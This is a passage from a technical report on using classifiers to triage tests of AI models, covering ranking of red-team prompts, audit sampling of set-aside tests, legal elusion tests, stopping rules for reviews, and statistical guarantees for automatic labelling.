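| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |

To find failures in ViT-H/14, a tester would have to label about 75 images per failure using a generic topic, 12 to 14 using Domino's captions and 3.5 using AdaVision's topics. People had found the AdaVision topics by testing ViT-H/14, but they also worked on ResNet-50. The comparison favoured Domino in one respect by leaving out captions that made no sense or did not mention the right object. These made up 61.6% of Domino's template captions and 33.3% of its other captions across both models.

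These rates exclude the labels people gave while finding the topics. They also depend only on the topics' names, since no classifier sorted the new images. The large gain therefore shows the value of having a person narrow "banana" to "banana on a kitchen countertop", but it is little evidence of how much sorting helps.

### Ranking prompts that have not failed yet

The study by Broadwater and Broadwater (September 2026) does isolate the effect of a ranking. Their boosted trees ranked the prompts that had not failed in the first run of five responses, without using the results of the separate run of 150. To keep the test fair, the researchers scored each prompt with trees trained only on prompts from other categories of harmful request.

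A hidden failure is a prompt that produced no unsafe response in the first run but at least one in the second.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Prompts in the top tenth of the ranking | 493 | 561 |
| Hidden failures in the top tenth | 201 (40.8%) | 40 (7.13%) |
| Lift | 2.54 | 1.87 |
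| Share of all hidden failures in the top tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| Prompts per hidden failure, random order | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Prompts per hidden failure, top tenth | 2.5 | 14.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the lift is 2.30 to 2.81 for Qwen and 1.34 to 2.36 for Gemma, so both rankings did better than chance. Although Gemma had the lower lift, its ranking saved more prompts per failure (about 12, compared with about 4 for Qwen) because Gemma's failures were rarer.

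Most hidden failures were outside the top tenth. For Qwen, this was partly unavoidable because the top tenth held only 493 prompts and there were 790 hidden failures, so even a perfect ranking would have found only 62% of them. For Gemma, a perfect ranking would have put all 214 in the top tenth, but the trees put 40 there.

Ranking by similarity to the five nearest known failures found 190 hidden failures for Qwen and 36 for Gemma, almost as many as the trees found. Most of the saving seems to come from the embeddings and from having some known failures to compare with.

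#### How reliable the labels were

All the labels in the experiment came from an automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. To check it, one of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Their labels matched on 80.0% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.598. The researcher had also scored as failures 81.1% of the responses that the judge flagged, and the judge flagged 76.0% of the failures that the researcher identified.

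The judge's errors affect both the training labels and the labels used to measure the result. If the judge tends to misjudge one type of prompt, the trees can learn to predict its mistakes, and those predictions will count as successes in the measured lift. The ranking might then be less useful to someone who disagrees with the judge.

#### What the ranking saves

The ranking mainly saves computing. Each prompt in the longer run needs 150 responses, so checking Qwen's top tenth takes 73,950 responses, far more than a person would read. The quoted 10% budget leaves out the first run of 28,470 responses. A tester with one output per test could use the same kind of ranking, but the study did not measure how much reading that would save.

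Huang and colleagues also report that their method, ProEval, reduces the number of tests run. Its tests exposed failures at about two to five times the rate of tests from other methods that generate them with a language model.

### A ranking that works for one model can fail for another

Some of the rankings that Broadwater and Broadwater tried did worse than chance. Putting the longest prompts first gave a lift of 1.64 for Gemma but 0.82 for Qwen, so a tester using it on Qwen would have found fewer failures than by choosing prompts at random. Trees trained on features of clusters of similar prompts gave a lift of 2.30 for Qwen but 0.84 for Gemma. Trees trained only on simple measurements of the text gave a lift of 2.48 for Qwen, nearly as high as the best method, but 1.12 for Gemma, barely better than chance.

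A tester who changes the target model should therefore measure the lift again, by labelling some top-ranked tests and some random ones and comparing the two failure rates. This takes few labels if failures are reasonably common.

The estimate becomes unreliable when failures are very rare. Broadwater and Broadwater repeated their experiment with Qwen on StrongREJECT, a smaller set of 313 harmful requests. When Qwen had instructions to be careful about safety, the top tenth of the ranking had a lift of 4.98, the highest in the study. But that lift came from finding one of only two hidden failures. Without those instructions, the top tenth contained 3 of 21 hidden failures, and a random tenth would have contained about 2.

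### The last failures cost the most

The saving also depends on how many of the failures the tester wants to find. Suppose the tester in the worked example reads the 200 flagged tests first, then the 800 set-aside tests in random order. The table compares the average number of labels this tester needs with the average for a tester who reads the whole pool in random order.

| Failures found | Labels without triage | Labels with triage | Saving |
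|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 793 | 200 | 75% |
| 90 of 100 | 892 | 581 | 35% |
| 95 of 100 | 942 | 772 | 18% |
| All 100 | 991 | 963 | 3% |

Triage saves a tester three quarters of the labels if finding 80 of the 100 failures is enough, but almost none if the tester needs all 100. The 20 failures of kind B are scattered among the set-aside tests, where the classifier doesn't help find them.

Systems that send doubtful cases to a person show the same pattern. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in a table of data from published clinical trials. Two AI agents extract each value separately, and a person reviews the cells where the agents disagree or where a further check cannot confirm the value. These cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. About 27% of the reviewed cells were wrong, so a reviewer would read 3.7 cells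 per error, compared with about 9.5 if they read the whole table in random order.

Reviewing those cells would raise the table's accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, compared with 93.00% for reviewing the same number at random. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the reviewer corrects every error in the queue, so a real reviewer would gain somewhat less. They then extended the review to cells that both agents had left empty, which brought accuracy to 98.04% with 63.4% of the table reviewed. Triage helped very little at this stage, because the extra review added 2.8 percentage points and choosing the same number of the remaining cells at random would add about 2.7.

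The saving also shrank as the target score rose in *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes software that classifies detections from test drives and passes those it is least confident about to a person. The software alone averaged an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.2%. Raising the score to 90% took 29.3% of the time needed to label every detection by hand. Raising it to 100% took 90% of the full hand-labelling time, because some of the software's errors were among its more confident answers.

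Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, found a similar decline when deciding which tests of an AI agent to run again. They had 824 recorded runs of 70 airline tasks and weighted each failure from 1 to 5 by its consequences, so an irreversible action counted more than a failed search. Their method chooses the next run using the results so far and features of each task, such as whether it involves a payment. The table compares its weighted failure score with the score from spreading the runs evenly.

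| Runs | Even spread | Adaptive choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.2 | 215.4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 124.1 | 374.7 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 372.3 | 906.2 | 2.4 |
| 700 | 858.0 | 1,053.6 | 1.2 |

The ratio must approach 1 as the budget nears all 824 runs, since both methods then run nearly everything. A program decided whether each run had failed, so the method saved agent runs but no human labels. The score also counts a task again each time it fails. Part of the advantage at 50 runs may therefore come from repeating tasks already known to fail, from which a tester would learn little.

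### Many failures of the same kind

The number of labels per failure found is a misleading measure when the failures are near-repeats. A tester who has read ten neutral statements about identity that the sentiment classifier marked as negative learns little from the eleventh. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, advise developers on which records of an AI application's behaviour to read. They warn that using a classifier to flag likely failures favours problems the classifier can already detect.

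In the worked example, the 200 flagged tests contain 80 failures, all of kind A. A random selection of 200 tests would contain about 20 failures, 16 of kind A and 4 of kind B, and would miss kind B entirely only about 1% of the time. With the same number of labels, triage finds about four times as many failures but misses kind B.

Choosing tests for variety is an alternative, but its measured gain in finding failures is small. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* ordered tests for 46 language tasks so that each test differed as much as possible from those already chosen. It scored each ordering by how early the failures appeared. The method that was best on the most tasks improved this score over random order by 7.0% on average and 30.3% at most.

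## How can a tester find out what the classifier wrongly set aside?

The tester has read the 200 flagged tests and found 80 failures, but does not know how many of the 800 set-aside tests also fail. The tester can estimate this number by labelling an audit sample, a random selection of the set-aside tests. Much of the advice below comes from lawyers searching for evidence and researchers compiling medical reviews, who have studied this problem for longer than people who test AI models.

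### Why accuracy on labelled tests is a poor guide

The tester's labels come from the top of the ranking. They can show, for example, that 40% of the flagged tests fail, or that the classifier is good at telling failing statements about identity from passing ones. Keeping some of these labels out of training gives a fairer measure of the classifier's accuracy on such tests, but it doesn't reveal failures that the classifier ranked low, such as compliments that the target model got wrong.

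*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no calculation based only on labels for the flagged tests can show how many failures the classifier set aside. A second pool could have the same labels on its 200 flagged tests, but failures in all 800 set-aside tests. The tester's labels would be identical in both pools, so any calculation based on them would give the same answer for both. A method that has to be right in every pool can therefore guarantee only that the classifier missed no more than 800 failures.

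A tester still needs to check that the classifier isn't that bad, even though nobody expects it to be.

### Auditing 100 set-aside tests

The tester first freezes the classifier and the list of 800 set-aside tests, then picks 100 of them with a random number generator and labels them. Picking tests that look interesting, or those the classifier is least sure about, might find more failures, but the arithmetic below would no longer apply.

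Suppose all 100 pass. If a share p of the set-aside tests fail, the chance that n random tests all pass is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 tests, p is 2.95%, or about 24 failures among 800. The rule of three approximates p as 3 ÷ n. The formula for p assumes an unlimited supply of set-aside tests, but the tester has read an eighth of them. An exact calculation for 800 tests, using the hypergeometric distribution, lowers the bound to 22. With 80 failures already found, recall is then at least 80 ÷ (80 + 22), or 78%.

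The set-aside tests in the example contain 20 failures, and an audit of 100 tests would miss every failure 6.7% of the time. In that case, the bound of 22 failures would still be correct, but a tester would be wrong to take the clean sample as proof that the classifier had missed nothing.

The audit sample would most likely contain two failures. The tester would then estimate that 2% of the set-aside tests fail, which is 16 tests, and that recall is 80 ÷ 96, or 83%. The exact upper bound would be 47 missed failures, so the tester could be confident only that recall is at least 63%.

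A tighter bound takes many more labels. The table shows how many tests must be labelled, with no failures among them, to reach a given 95% bound. The figures for a very large pool come from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, and those in the last column come from the exact calculation for 800 tests.

| Upper bound on the missed-failure rate | Missed failures among 800 | Labels needed, very large pool | Labels needed, pool of 800 |
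|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 29 | 28 |
| 5% | 40 | 59 | 55 |
| 2% | 16 | 149 | 128 |
| 1% | 8 | 299 | 226 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 598 | 360 |

In a large pool, halving the bound requires roughly twice as many labels. The size of the pool hardly affects the bound on the failure rate, so 299 clean labels give a bound of 1% for 80,000 set-aside tests as well, but that still allows up to 800 failures.

An audit does not always support the bound the tester planned for. If there were 20 failures among the 800, an audit of 226 tests would find five or six of them on average, and the tester could not conclude that there were at most eight.

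There is a limit to how many labels a tester could save by choosing tests more cleverly. Suppose the tester wants to rule out m or more failures among N set-aside tests, accepts a probability δ of doing so wrongly, and wants a probability 1 − β of succeeding when there are no failures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that, when there are no failures, this takes an average of at least (1 − β − δ) × N ÷ m labels, even if the tester uses each label to decide which test to read next. With β and δ both at 5%, ruling out 20 or more failures among 800 tests takes an average of at least 36 labels. A simple random sample needs about 110, so a better method could save at most about two thirds of the labels.

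Sampling only from the set-aside tests also takes fewer labels than sampling from the whole pool, because any missed failures must be among the set-aside tests. By the formula for large pools, the tester needs 119 clean labels from the set-aside tests, or 149 from the whole pool, to show that missed failures make up at most 2% of the 1,000 tests.

### An audit of 6,729 exclusions

In *TensorBound*, Li, Sha and Chen (2026) carried out a larger audit of this type. They looked at software that prepares AI models to run on particular hardware, and studied bugs in which a value loses its correct link to the memory or operations it depends on. They collected 7,509 public records, most of them bug reports, and used language models to filter them. The models excluded 6,729 and passed on 780, of which human reviewers eventually confirmed 264 as such bugs.

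Li and colleagues froze the models' decisions, then drew a random audit sample of 600 excluded records, in three lots of 200. Two people judged each record without knowing what the models had decided, and settled their disagreements afterwards. They found no missed bugs in the first lot, three in the second and one in the third.

Four bugs in 600 records imply 6,729 × 4 ÷ 600, or about 45, among all the exclusions. The estimated recall of the filter is therefore

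264 ÷ (264 + 44.86) = 85.5%

The estimate is rough because the sample contained only four missed bugs. The exact 95% interval for the total number of missed bugs is 14 to 111. If the total were below 14, the chance of finding four or more in the sample would be below 2.5%. If it were above 111, the chance of finding four or fewer would also be below 2.5%. Recall would be 95.0% with 14 missed bugs and 70.4% with 111.

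The audit was originally designed to check that at least 95% of the exclusions were correct. The exclusions met this standard, since 99.3% of those sampled were correct and the lower confidence bound was 98.5%. But the standard was weak, because if exactly 95% of the exclusions had been correct, the models would have missed about 336 bugs and recall would have been only 44%. When a classifier sets aside very many items, a tester should convert the missed-failure rate into a number of failures and compare it with the number already found.

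### Elusion tests in litigation

The parties to a lawsuit often have to hand over documents relevant to the case. Their lawyers can read down a ranked list until relevant documents become scarce, then run an elusion test by reading a random sample of the rest. Elusion is the share of the unread documents that are relevant, which is equivalent to the missed-failure rate.

Courts sometimes order these tests. In Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, the two sides were "bitterly divided" over whether Deal Genius had handed over all its relevant emails, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. In January 2023, the court ordered Deal Genius to test a sample of the emails it had left out. The company also had to hand over any relevant emails it found in the sample and disclose how many emails it had left out and how many it had sampled, according to the decision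 published by FindLaw.

In the simplest version, lawyers accept the review only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (2017), calls this accept-on-zero testing and argues that it is too strict to be useful. In the worked example, a tester who wants to be 95% sure that recall is at least 70% must rule out 35 or more missed failures, which takes a sample of 65 tests with no failures. The true recall is 80%, but a sample of 65 would contain at least one of the 20 missed failures 82% of the time, so the tester would usually fail to confirm that recall is at least 70%. Dimm calculated that, when the required recall is 70%, a review passes more often than it fails only if its recall is above 94%.

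A single borderline judgement can also turn a failed test into a passed one. Someone who reads dozens of irrelevant documents in a row may start to mark doubtful ones as irrelevant too. Testers can reduce this risk by mixing some flagged tests into the audit sample, so that the labeller doesn't know which ones the classifier predicted would pass. They should leave the flagged tests out of the calculation.

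Elusion tests sample only unread documents, so they also miss relevant documents that a person read and wrongly marked as irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026) gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents alone suggests a recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to 37%, mostly because 40% of the documents marked irrelevant were in fact relevant.

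The same article reports a real case from June 2026, in which the law firm Redgrave compared two estimates of recall for one review. The estimate from an elusion test was 100%. The estimate from an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the reviewers had marked it, was 64%. The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but judges in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices have also refused to accept elusion tests alone. A tester faces the same risk if they label flagged tests "pass" by mistake, and can check for such mistakes by relabelling a random selection of the flagged tests they labelled "pass".

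### Why a run of passes is not a safe signal to stop

Many people stop reading after a certain number of irrelevant items in a row. This rule is easy to follow, and some tools have it built in. According to *ASReview LAB v.2*, users of that program can set a number of consecutive irrelevant records, after which a message suggests stopping or switching to another model.

The rule would be reasonable if the items came up in random order, but the classifier has sorted them by predicted relevance. A long run of irrelevant items may only mean that the reader has finished the kinds of item the classifier recognises. In the worked example, the 80 failures of kind A come first. If the 20 failures of kind B are scattered at random among the remaining 800 tests, there is a 27% chance that the first 50 of those tests contain none. If the classifier ranks compliments last, the tester will always see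 a long run of passes before the first failure of kind B.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, measured how often the rule goes wrong by simulating 100 searches of each of 21 collections of research articles that people had already labelled as relevant or irrelevant. Stopping after 50 irrelevant articles in a row saved 41% of the reading on average, but recall fell short of the 95% target in 39% of the searches. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, report that recall was no higher than 53% in the worst 5% of searches on one collection.

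Waiting for a longer run of irrelevant articles before stopping doesn't solve the problem, because the right length depends on the collection. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran 35,000 simulated searches on five collections with ASReview. They measured the longest run of irrelevant articles between two relevant ones, which a reader would have to read through to find every relevant article. This run averaged 2% of the articles in one collection and 31% in another, and it reached 61% in one search.

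The study also tested two other popular rules:

- **Stopping after a fixed share of the collection.** To find every relevant article, readers had to go through an average of 2.9% of one collection and 76.9% of another.
- **Estimating the number of relevant articles from an initial random sample, then stopping after finding that many.** This worked in only 2% of the searches. In about 40% the estimate was too high, so the reader would have gone through the whole collection without reaching it, and in most of the others it was too low. One search missed 84 relevant articles.

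Kempny and colleagues required a rule to find every relevant article, while Callaghan and Müller-Hansen required only 95%. But the collections differ so much that a lower target would be unlikely to make any of the three rules reliable.

A fixed rule for when to stop reading gives the least protection when the classifier is poor and has missed the most. According to *Strategizing AI utilization for psychological literature screening* (2025), a reader who follows such a rule may stop too early when the ranking is poor and too late when it is good.

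Reviewers' practice does not yet reflect these findings. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 published reviews in which software excluded articles that nobody read. In 57 of them, the reviewers did not state when or why they had stopped reading. According to Callaghan and colleagues, the handbook of Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, did not recommend stopping early as of 2024.

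### Why checking again and again breaks the guarantee

A tester whose audit sample contains failures will naturally add them to the training labels, retrain the classifier and audit again. Many lawyers do this, repeating the elusion test until they get a good result. But each new audit is another chance to draw, by luck, a sample without failures.

Suppose the 800 set-aside tests contain 23 failures, one more than the bound of 22 allows. A single audit that samples 100 of them would find no failures 4.4% of the time, which is within the 5% risk the tester accepted. If retraining doesn't help, every new audit again draws from 800 tests with 23 failures, and the chance that at least one audit finds no failures is 20% after five audits and 36% after ten. If the tester stops at the first audit that finds no failures and reports the usual bound, the real risk of error is several times the stated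 5%.

A single early result can be misleading. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the first lot of 200 records contained no missed bugs, which alone would have suggested a recall of 100%. The second lot alone would have suggested 72%. They used all 600 records for their estimate.

Stopping as soon as estimated recall reaches the target has the same flaw. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives an example in which every document in a collection is relevant. A lawyer wants to find half of them and has marked 10 at random in advance to track progress. When the fifth marked document turns up, the estimated recall is 50% and the lawyer stops. But the fifth of 10 random documents comes, on average, 5/11 of the way through the collection, so the true recall averages about 45%.

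#### How to check more than once

The simplest correction is to set the maximum number of audits in advance and divide the accepted risk among them. A tester who plans up to five audits and accepts a total risk of 5% allows 1% for each. A clean sample then has to contain about 154 tests, instead of 100, to give the same bound of 2.95%. The number of labels needed per audit grows slowly as more audits are planned. Even with ten planned, each would need fewer than twice as many labels as a single audit.

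Every audit of a new classifier also needs new labels. Once the tester has used an audit sample to improve the classifier, they can't infer anything about the remaining tests from good results on that sample. Testers who want to check the results after every label can use anytime-valid methods, which give wider bounds that hold no matter when the tester stops. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that the tester must choose any such method before seeing the labels.

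Dimm's solution is a test in several stages. For a target recall of 75%, the lawyer draws documents at random from the whole collection until 25 of them are relevant. The lawyer accepts the review if it had already found at least 24 of the 25, and rejects it if it had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise the lawyer continues to 50 relevant documents, then to 100, 200 and 400 if needed, with different limits at each stage. Dimm calculated all the limits together, so that the total chance of accepting a review with recall below 70% is at most 2.5%, as is the total chance of rejecting one with recall above 80%. In a pool where 10% of tests fail, finding the first 25 failures at random takes about 250 labels, so this method suits pools of many more than 1,000 tests.

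A tester choosing among several cut-offs for setting tests aside can audit them one after another without dividing the risk among the audits, if the tester has fixed the cut-offs and the acceptable number of missed failures in advance. The tester starts with the cut-off that sets aside the fewest tests and moves on to the next only if the audit passes. At the first failed audit, the tester stops and uses the last cut-off that passed.

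This works because each cut-off sets aside every test the previous one did and some more, so the number of missed failures can't fall from one cut-off to the next. The tester can end up with a bad cut-off only if the first one that misses too many failures passes its audit, which means taking the 5% risk only once.

### Stopping rules that guarantee recall

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a rule for deciding when to stop reading a ranked list. After working through the top of the ranking, the reader reads the remaining items in random order. After each item, the reader calculates how likely it would be to find so few relevant ones if recall were still below the target, and stops when this probability drops below 5%.

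The rule is reliable but saves little work. In the simulations with a 95% recall target, only 3.3% of searches missed the target, and readers saved an average of 15% of the reading. The saving is small because a high target leaves little room for missed items. In one collection, 47 of 5,999 articles were relevant. When the simulated reader had found 45 of them, 5,029 articles remained, and the reader had to show that fewer than three of these were relevant.

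In the worked example, a tester with a 95% target would typically have to read about 700 of the 800 set-aside tests, partly because the tester needs to find 15 of the 20 failures of kind B.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tried a version without random reading, which treats the most recently read items in the ranking as a random sample. It did slightly better, saving 17% and falling short in under 1% of searches. It assumes that items high in the ranking are at least as likely to be relevant as those further down. That held in their collections, but it would not hold for a tester whose classifier ranks an unfamiliar kind of failure near the bottom.

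The reader checks after every item, but neither version formally accounts for this repeated checking, as Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge. In a million simulated samples for each of six scenarios, readers using the random version stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended, so the effect seems small in practice.

#### Fixing the stopping point in advance

Lewis and colleagues avoid repeated checking altogether. Before the review starts, someone labels a random sample of the whole collection, and the reviewers work without knowing which documents are in it. Suppose the sample contains r relevant documents. The review stops when the reviewers have come across a certain number of them, j, which depends only on r, the target recall t and the accepted risk α. It is the smallest j for which

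P(fewer than j successes in r tries, each with probability t) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the target is 80% recall, the accepted risk of missing it is 5%, and the sample contains 14 relevant documents. The reviewers then have to find all 14 before they stop. They would stop too early only if all 14 were among the less than 80% of relevant documents found by then, and the chance of that is at most 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Because j, the number of sample documents they must find, is fixed in advance, they get only one chance to stop too early by luck.

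A larger sample lets testers stop earlier. The last column of the table shows how many tests someone would have to label at random, on average, if 10% of tests fail.

| Failures in the random sample | Must find before stopping | Share of the sample's failures | Tests to label for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 140 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 300 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 500 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 1,580 |

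With a small sample, the review often continues far beyond the target, because the last relevant document in the sample may be near the bottom of the ranking. In simulations with news articles, Lewis and colleagues found that the largest of 100 reviews on one subject took 14 times as much work with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. The smallest sample required the least work for a subject so rare that random sampling turned up about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one.

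For a tester with only 1,000 tests, labelling 300 in advance would use up much of the saving from triage, so auditing the set-aside tests is more practical. The method of Lewis and colleagues makes more sense when the tester has a pool of 50,000 tests, where 300 labels are a small part of the work, and needs a recall figure that others can rely on.

### When the tester already knows enough

Recall is not always the right goal. If 80 failures are enough to show that the sentiment classifier needs retraining, the developers can act now without finding the other 20. But if a single missed failure could cause serious harm, even 95% recall may be too low.

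Two recent papers therefore base the decision to stop on what the reader needs to know. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) compares the cost of reading more documents with the expected benefit. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, its rules generally gave better value than rules with a recall target, under the assumed costs and benefits. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes stopping when the articles read so far contain enough information for a decision. On reviews of medical diagnostic tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and most conclusions were consistent with those from all the evidence.

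Neither approach shows how many relevant items remain. Callaghan and colleagues recommend that people who stop because of cost or time still estimate and report their recall at that point. For a tester, this means auditing the set-aside tests even after deciding to read no further down the ranking.

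## When can a predicted label replace the tester's?

AdaVision's users decide when its classifiers are accurate enough to let them skip the tests predicted to pass. This is harmless for a tester who only wants to find failures, because they claim nothing about the tests they skip. It becomes risky when a tester reports that, say, 800 tests passed although nobody has read them. The classifier's predictions have then replaced the tester's labels, so the tester needs evidence that few of those predictions are wrong.

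### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

In the worked example, the triage classifier predicts "fail" for 200 tests and "pass" for 800. It correctly predicts 80 failures and 780 passes, so its accuracy is 86%. A program that always predicted "pass" would label 900 of the 1,000 tests correctly, an accuracy of 90%, but would find no failures.

Accuracy counts two kinds of error equally. A false pass is a failure that the classifier predicts will pass, and a false fail is the reverse. The worked example has 20 false passes and 120 false fails. A false pass can let a fault reach the target model's users. A false fail wastes a few seconds if the tester reads every flagged test anyway. It wastes more time if flagged tests go straight to the developers, who would investigate 200 reports and find nothing wrong in 120 of them.

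The classifier's predicted passes are wrong 2.5% of the time and its predicted failures 60% of the time. A tester might therefore accept the predicted passes but should keep reading the predicted failures.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, handle the two errors with two cut-offs. In testing, a program would record a pass if the predicted chance of failure is below the lower cut-off and a failure if it is above the upper one. A person would label everything in between. The number of failures found depends only on the lower cut-off, because either the program or a person correctly labels every failure above it. The upper cut-off determines how many passes the program wrongly records as failures.

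If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, a person's time is best spent on tests with a predicted chance of failure near 50%. If a false pass is nine times as bad, it is best spent on tests near 10%. Counting a false fail as a loss of 1, recording "pass" for a test with a chance p of failing has an expected loss of 9p, and recording "fail" has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 10%.

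Muric and Minton assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the predicted probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 3% of the tests given a 3% chance of failing do fail. The expected number of false passes is then the sum of the probabilities below the lower cut-off. A triage classifier trained on a few dozen labels is unlikely to be that well calibrated. If it gave the 800 set-aside tests an average failure probability of 1%, the sum would be 8, but 20 fail. The tester therefore has to measure the error on labelled tests.

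### Choosing a cut-off from labelled tests

Threshold-based automatic labelling does this by looking for a confidence level above which the classifier is reliable. A person labels a random sample of tests, called validation data, which the classifier has not trained on. For each possible cut-off t, the tester calculates

e(t) = wrong predictions with confidence of at least t ÷ all predictions with confidence of at least t

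using only the validation data. The chosen cut-off is the lowest t for which

e(t) + safety margin ≤ tolerance

The program labels every test at or above the cut-off, and people label the rest. The safety margin is included in case the sample happens to contain fewer errors than usual.

Suppose the tester in the worked example labels a random 200 of the 800 set-aside tests and will accept an error rate of up to 5% among the predicted passes. The upper bound in the table is the highest error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of finding as few failures as the tester found, or fewer. The safety margin is the gap between this bound and the observed error rate.

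| Lowest confidence accepted | Labelled tests at or above it | Failures among them | Observed error | 95% upper bound | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | yes |
| 95% | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% | yes |
| 90% | 170 | 3 | 1.8% | 4.5% | yes |
| 80% | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% | no |

The tester works down from the strictest cut-off and stops at the first one that fails, which takes the 5% risk only once. The last row fails even though its observed error is half the tolerance, so the cut-off is 90%. About 680 of the 800 set-aside tests should lie at or above it, and the tester has already labelled 170 of these. Predicted labels can therefore replace the tester's on about 510 tests. (The bounds are slightly too cautious here, because they treat the supply of set-aside tests as unlimited.)

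A tolerance of 5% is high for a pool where only 10% of tests fail. With the bound of 4.5%, there could be up to about 30 failures among the 680 tests, compared with the 80 the tester found by reading the flagged tests. No cut-off in the table would pass with a tolerance of 2%. Even the strictest would need 149 labelled tests without a failure, and it has 60.

### How much validation data it takes

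*Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses this method because commercial labelling services such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth used it but published little about how it worked. The version it covers runs in rounds. In each one, a program trains a classifier, finds a cut-off, labels everything above it and removes those items from the pool. Before the next round, people label some of the remaining items, mostly ones the classifier is unsure about.

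Even a poor classifier can label part of a pool reliably. In one experiment, the items of one class formed a circle and those of the other formed a larger circle around it. No straight line separates the two, so the best linear classifier is wrong half the time. But the program worked in rounds, labelling only the items that each round's classifier predicted with high confidence. It labelled almost all the items this way, with an error below 1%.

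Validation can require more labels than training. Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² is enough to keep the true error within ε of the observed error, and that the method cannot work with many fewer. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many labels.

The table shows their results on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photos in 200 classes, with a tolerance of 10% and up to 10,000 further labels for training.

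| Validation labels | Share of the pool labelled automatically | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | – |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 6,000 | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| 8,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 32.2% | 9.0% |

With 2,000 validation labels, the program could not label any photos. One reason is that each class had its own cut-off, and 2,000 labels provide only about ten per class. A tester has just two classes, pass and fail, so the experiment on 20,000 film reviews, each positive or negative, is a better comparison. Given 500 training labels, 200 validation labels and a tolerance of 5%, the program labelled 68% of the reviews, with an error of 2.3%. With 1,000 validation labels, it labelled only 70%. But the reviews were half positive and half negative, whereas failures are usually rare, so a tester would need a lower tolerance and more labels.

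Leaving out the safety margin let the program label more items, but its average error no longer reliably stayed within the tolerance. On the film reviews, the average error stayed just below 5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was between 13% and 14% whenever the program labelled anything, above the tolerance of 10%. Even with the margin, two of the average errors in the table are slightly over the tolerance.

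### Probably approximately correct labels

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a firmer guarantee on the share of labels that are wrong. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a risk α. The method then labels every test, using experts for some and an AI model for the rest. With probability at least 1 − α, the share of wrong labels is at most ε. For 1,000 tests with ε = 2% and α = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 20 labels are wrong.

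The method needs an uncertainty score for every prediction and has four steps:

1. Draw items at random and have an expert label them.
2. For each uncertainty level u, use these labels to calculate an upper bound on L(u), the share of the whole dataset that the model mislabels with an uncertainty of u or less.
3. Find the lowest u at which the bound exceeds ε.
4. Have experts label every item with that uncertainty or more, and keep the model's labels for the rest.

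L(u) never falls as u rises, because the model labels more items. Let u* be the first level at which L(u) exceeds ε. Any cut-off up to u* is safe. The method can choose a higher one only if the bound calculated at u* is too low, which happens with probability at most α. The proof therefore needs only the bound at u* to hold, even though the method calculates one for every item in the dataset.

The guarantee requires the experts' labels to be correct and the first sample to be random. It holds even if the AI model is inaccurate or its uncertainty scores are uninformative, though with uninformative scores the experts have to label more items. It covers only the dataset that the sample came from, not future items.

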